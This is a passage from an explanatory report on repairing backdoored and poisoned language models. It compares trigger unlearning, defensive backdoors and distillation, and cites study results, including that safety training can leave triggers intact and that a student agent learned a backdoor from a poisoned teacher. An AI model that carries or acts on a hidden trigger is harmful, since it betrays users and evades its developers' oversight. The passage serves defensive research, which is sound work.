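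Refusal training is a clear example of suppression. In the models the team checked, the agent still recognised the defensive trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Developers of such an agent depend on the refusal holding in situations the training didn't cover. *Sleeper Agents* had reported a related problem in 2024. Training against harmful outputs seemed to teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

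Installing a defensive backdoor was less effective when a model already had several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, it erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the defensive backdoor then removed 19 of the 21 that the team followed up. When the developer knew one of the original triggers, training the model to ignore it also disabled the other original backdoors in 52 of 60 tests.

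These rates may not carry over to other agents. The experiments all used the same model and test environment, and most used the same training schedule. The result also depended on how the poisoned examples were written. The team took five cases where the original backdoor had survived and replanted it using examples from a different language model, and it then survived in only one. Unlike the control that Bouger and colleagues ran, these experiments do not separate the effect of the defensive backdoor from that of fine-tuning in general.

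Rachapudi and colleagues make a stronger claim for a similar method, which trains the suspect model on some extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. They report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards, with almost no loss of accuracy, and say the method requires no knowledge of the backdoor. But the first stage checks whether the model needs repair by comparing it with a clean model, which many developers don't have.

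Their work also suggests that any repair aimed at unknown triggers could damage a model's watermark. Some companies train their models to give a secret response to a secret phrase, so that they can later prove ownership. This kind of watermark works in the same way as a backdoor. Gradient ascent in the unlearning stage removed the backdoors but also damaged the watermark, so the team developed a gentler method.

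### Distilling the repaired model into a new one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* as a compromise between repair and retraining. The developer first suppresses the unwanted behaviour in the existing model, then trains a student with random initial parameters on that model's outputs. The student is unlikely to acquire an ability that the teacher never displays.

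A full distillation takes a lot of computation, so the team also tested a less intensive version in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with noise added to its parameters. More noise preserves less of the old model but makes the student slower to train. At the strongest setting, the method was about as thorough as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. For the $140 million training run estimated above, that would save $28–56 million. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would be a large advantage when most of the poison is unidentified.

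The experiments covered languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not planted backdoors. Distillation on clean text may work on backdoors too, because the trigger almost never appears in such text and the teacher therefore rarely produces the backdoor behaviour for the student to copy. But a student that starts from a noisy copy keeps some of the poisoned parameters, and nobody has measured how much noise is needed to remove a backdoor. The text used for distillation also has to be clean. Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work in which an attacker planted material in what a teacher agent observed, and the student learned a backdoor from the teacher's recorded actions.

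Existing distillation defences against backdoors tend to work in the opposite direction. In W2SDefense, which Rachapudi and colleagues describe, a clean model is the teacher and the suspect model is the student, so the developer again needs a clean model.

### How the case affects the choice

The type of attack determines which repairs are possible. Training a model to ignore a trigger does nothing against poison that has no trigger. If a clean-label attack makes a model misclassify one image, the developer can teach it the right label, but only if they know which image it is. If the attacker swapped labels, it may be better to correct them and continue training, since correct examples of the affected classes counteract the poison.

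A developer who still has a copy of the model from before it was poisoned has little use for these repairs. Huang and colleagues had in mind someone who downloads a finished model from the internet and has neither an earlier copy nor the training data.

For backdoors from pretraining, the best evidence comes from the Gaperon models. Bouger and colleagues found that removing either the French or the German backdoor suppressed the other in the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing a lowercase-text backdoor that they had added later also weakened both. So a developer may be able to weaken an old backdoor by planting a new one and then removing it. But these backdoors made simple changes of style, and the fixed-sentence backdoors again resisted removal.

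The language models whose repair is described here had at most 8 billion parameters. Much larger models cost the most to retrain, so repair is most attractive for them, but there is also the least evidence that it works on them. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger image models, which is a reason for caution, although the result may not apply to language models.

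The developer's knowledge of the attack affects testing as much as repair. If the trigger is known, the developer can run the repaired model on thousands of triggered inputs and try another method if the first one fails. Without the trigger, the developer can't directly tell whether the repair worked, but could plant several test backdoors, train the model to ignore only one of them, and check whether the others disappear too. If the others survive, the attacker's backdoor may well have survived too. If they disappear, the result still applies only to backdoors similar to the planted ones.
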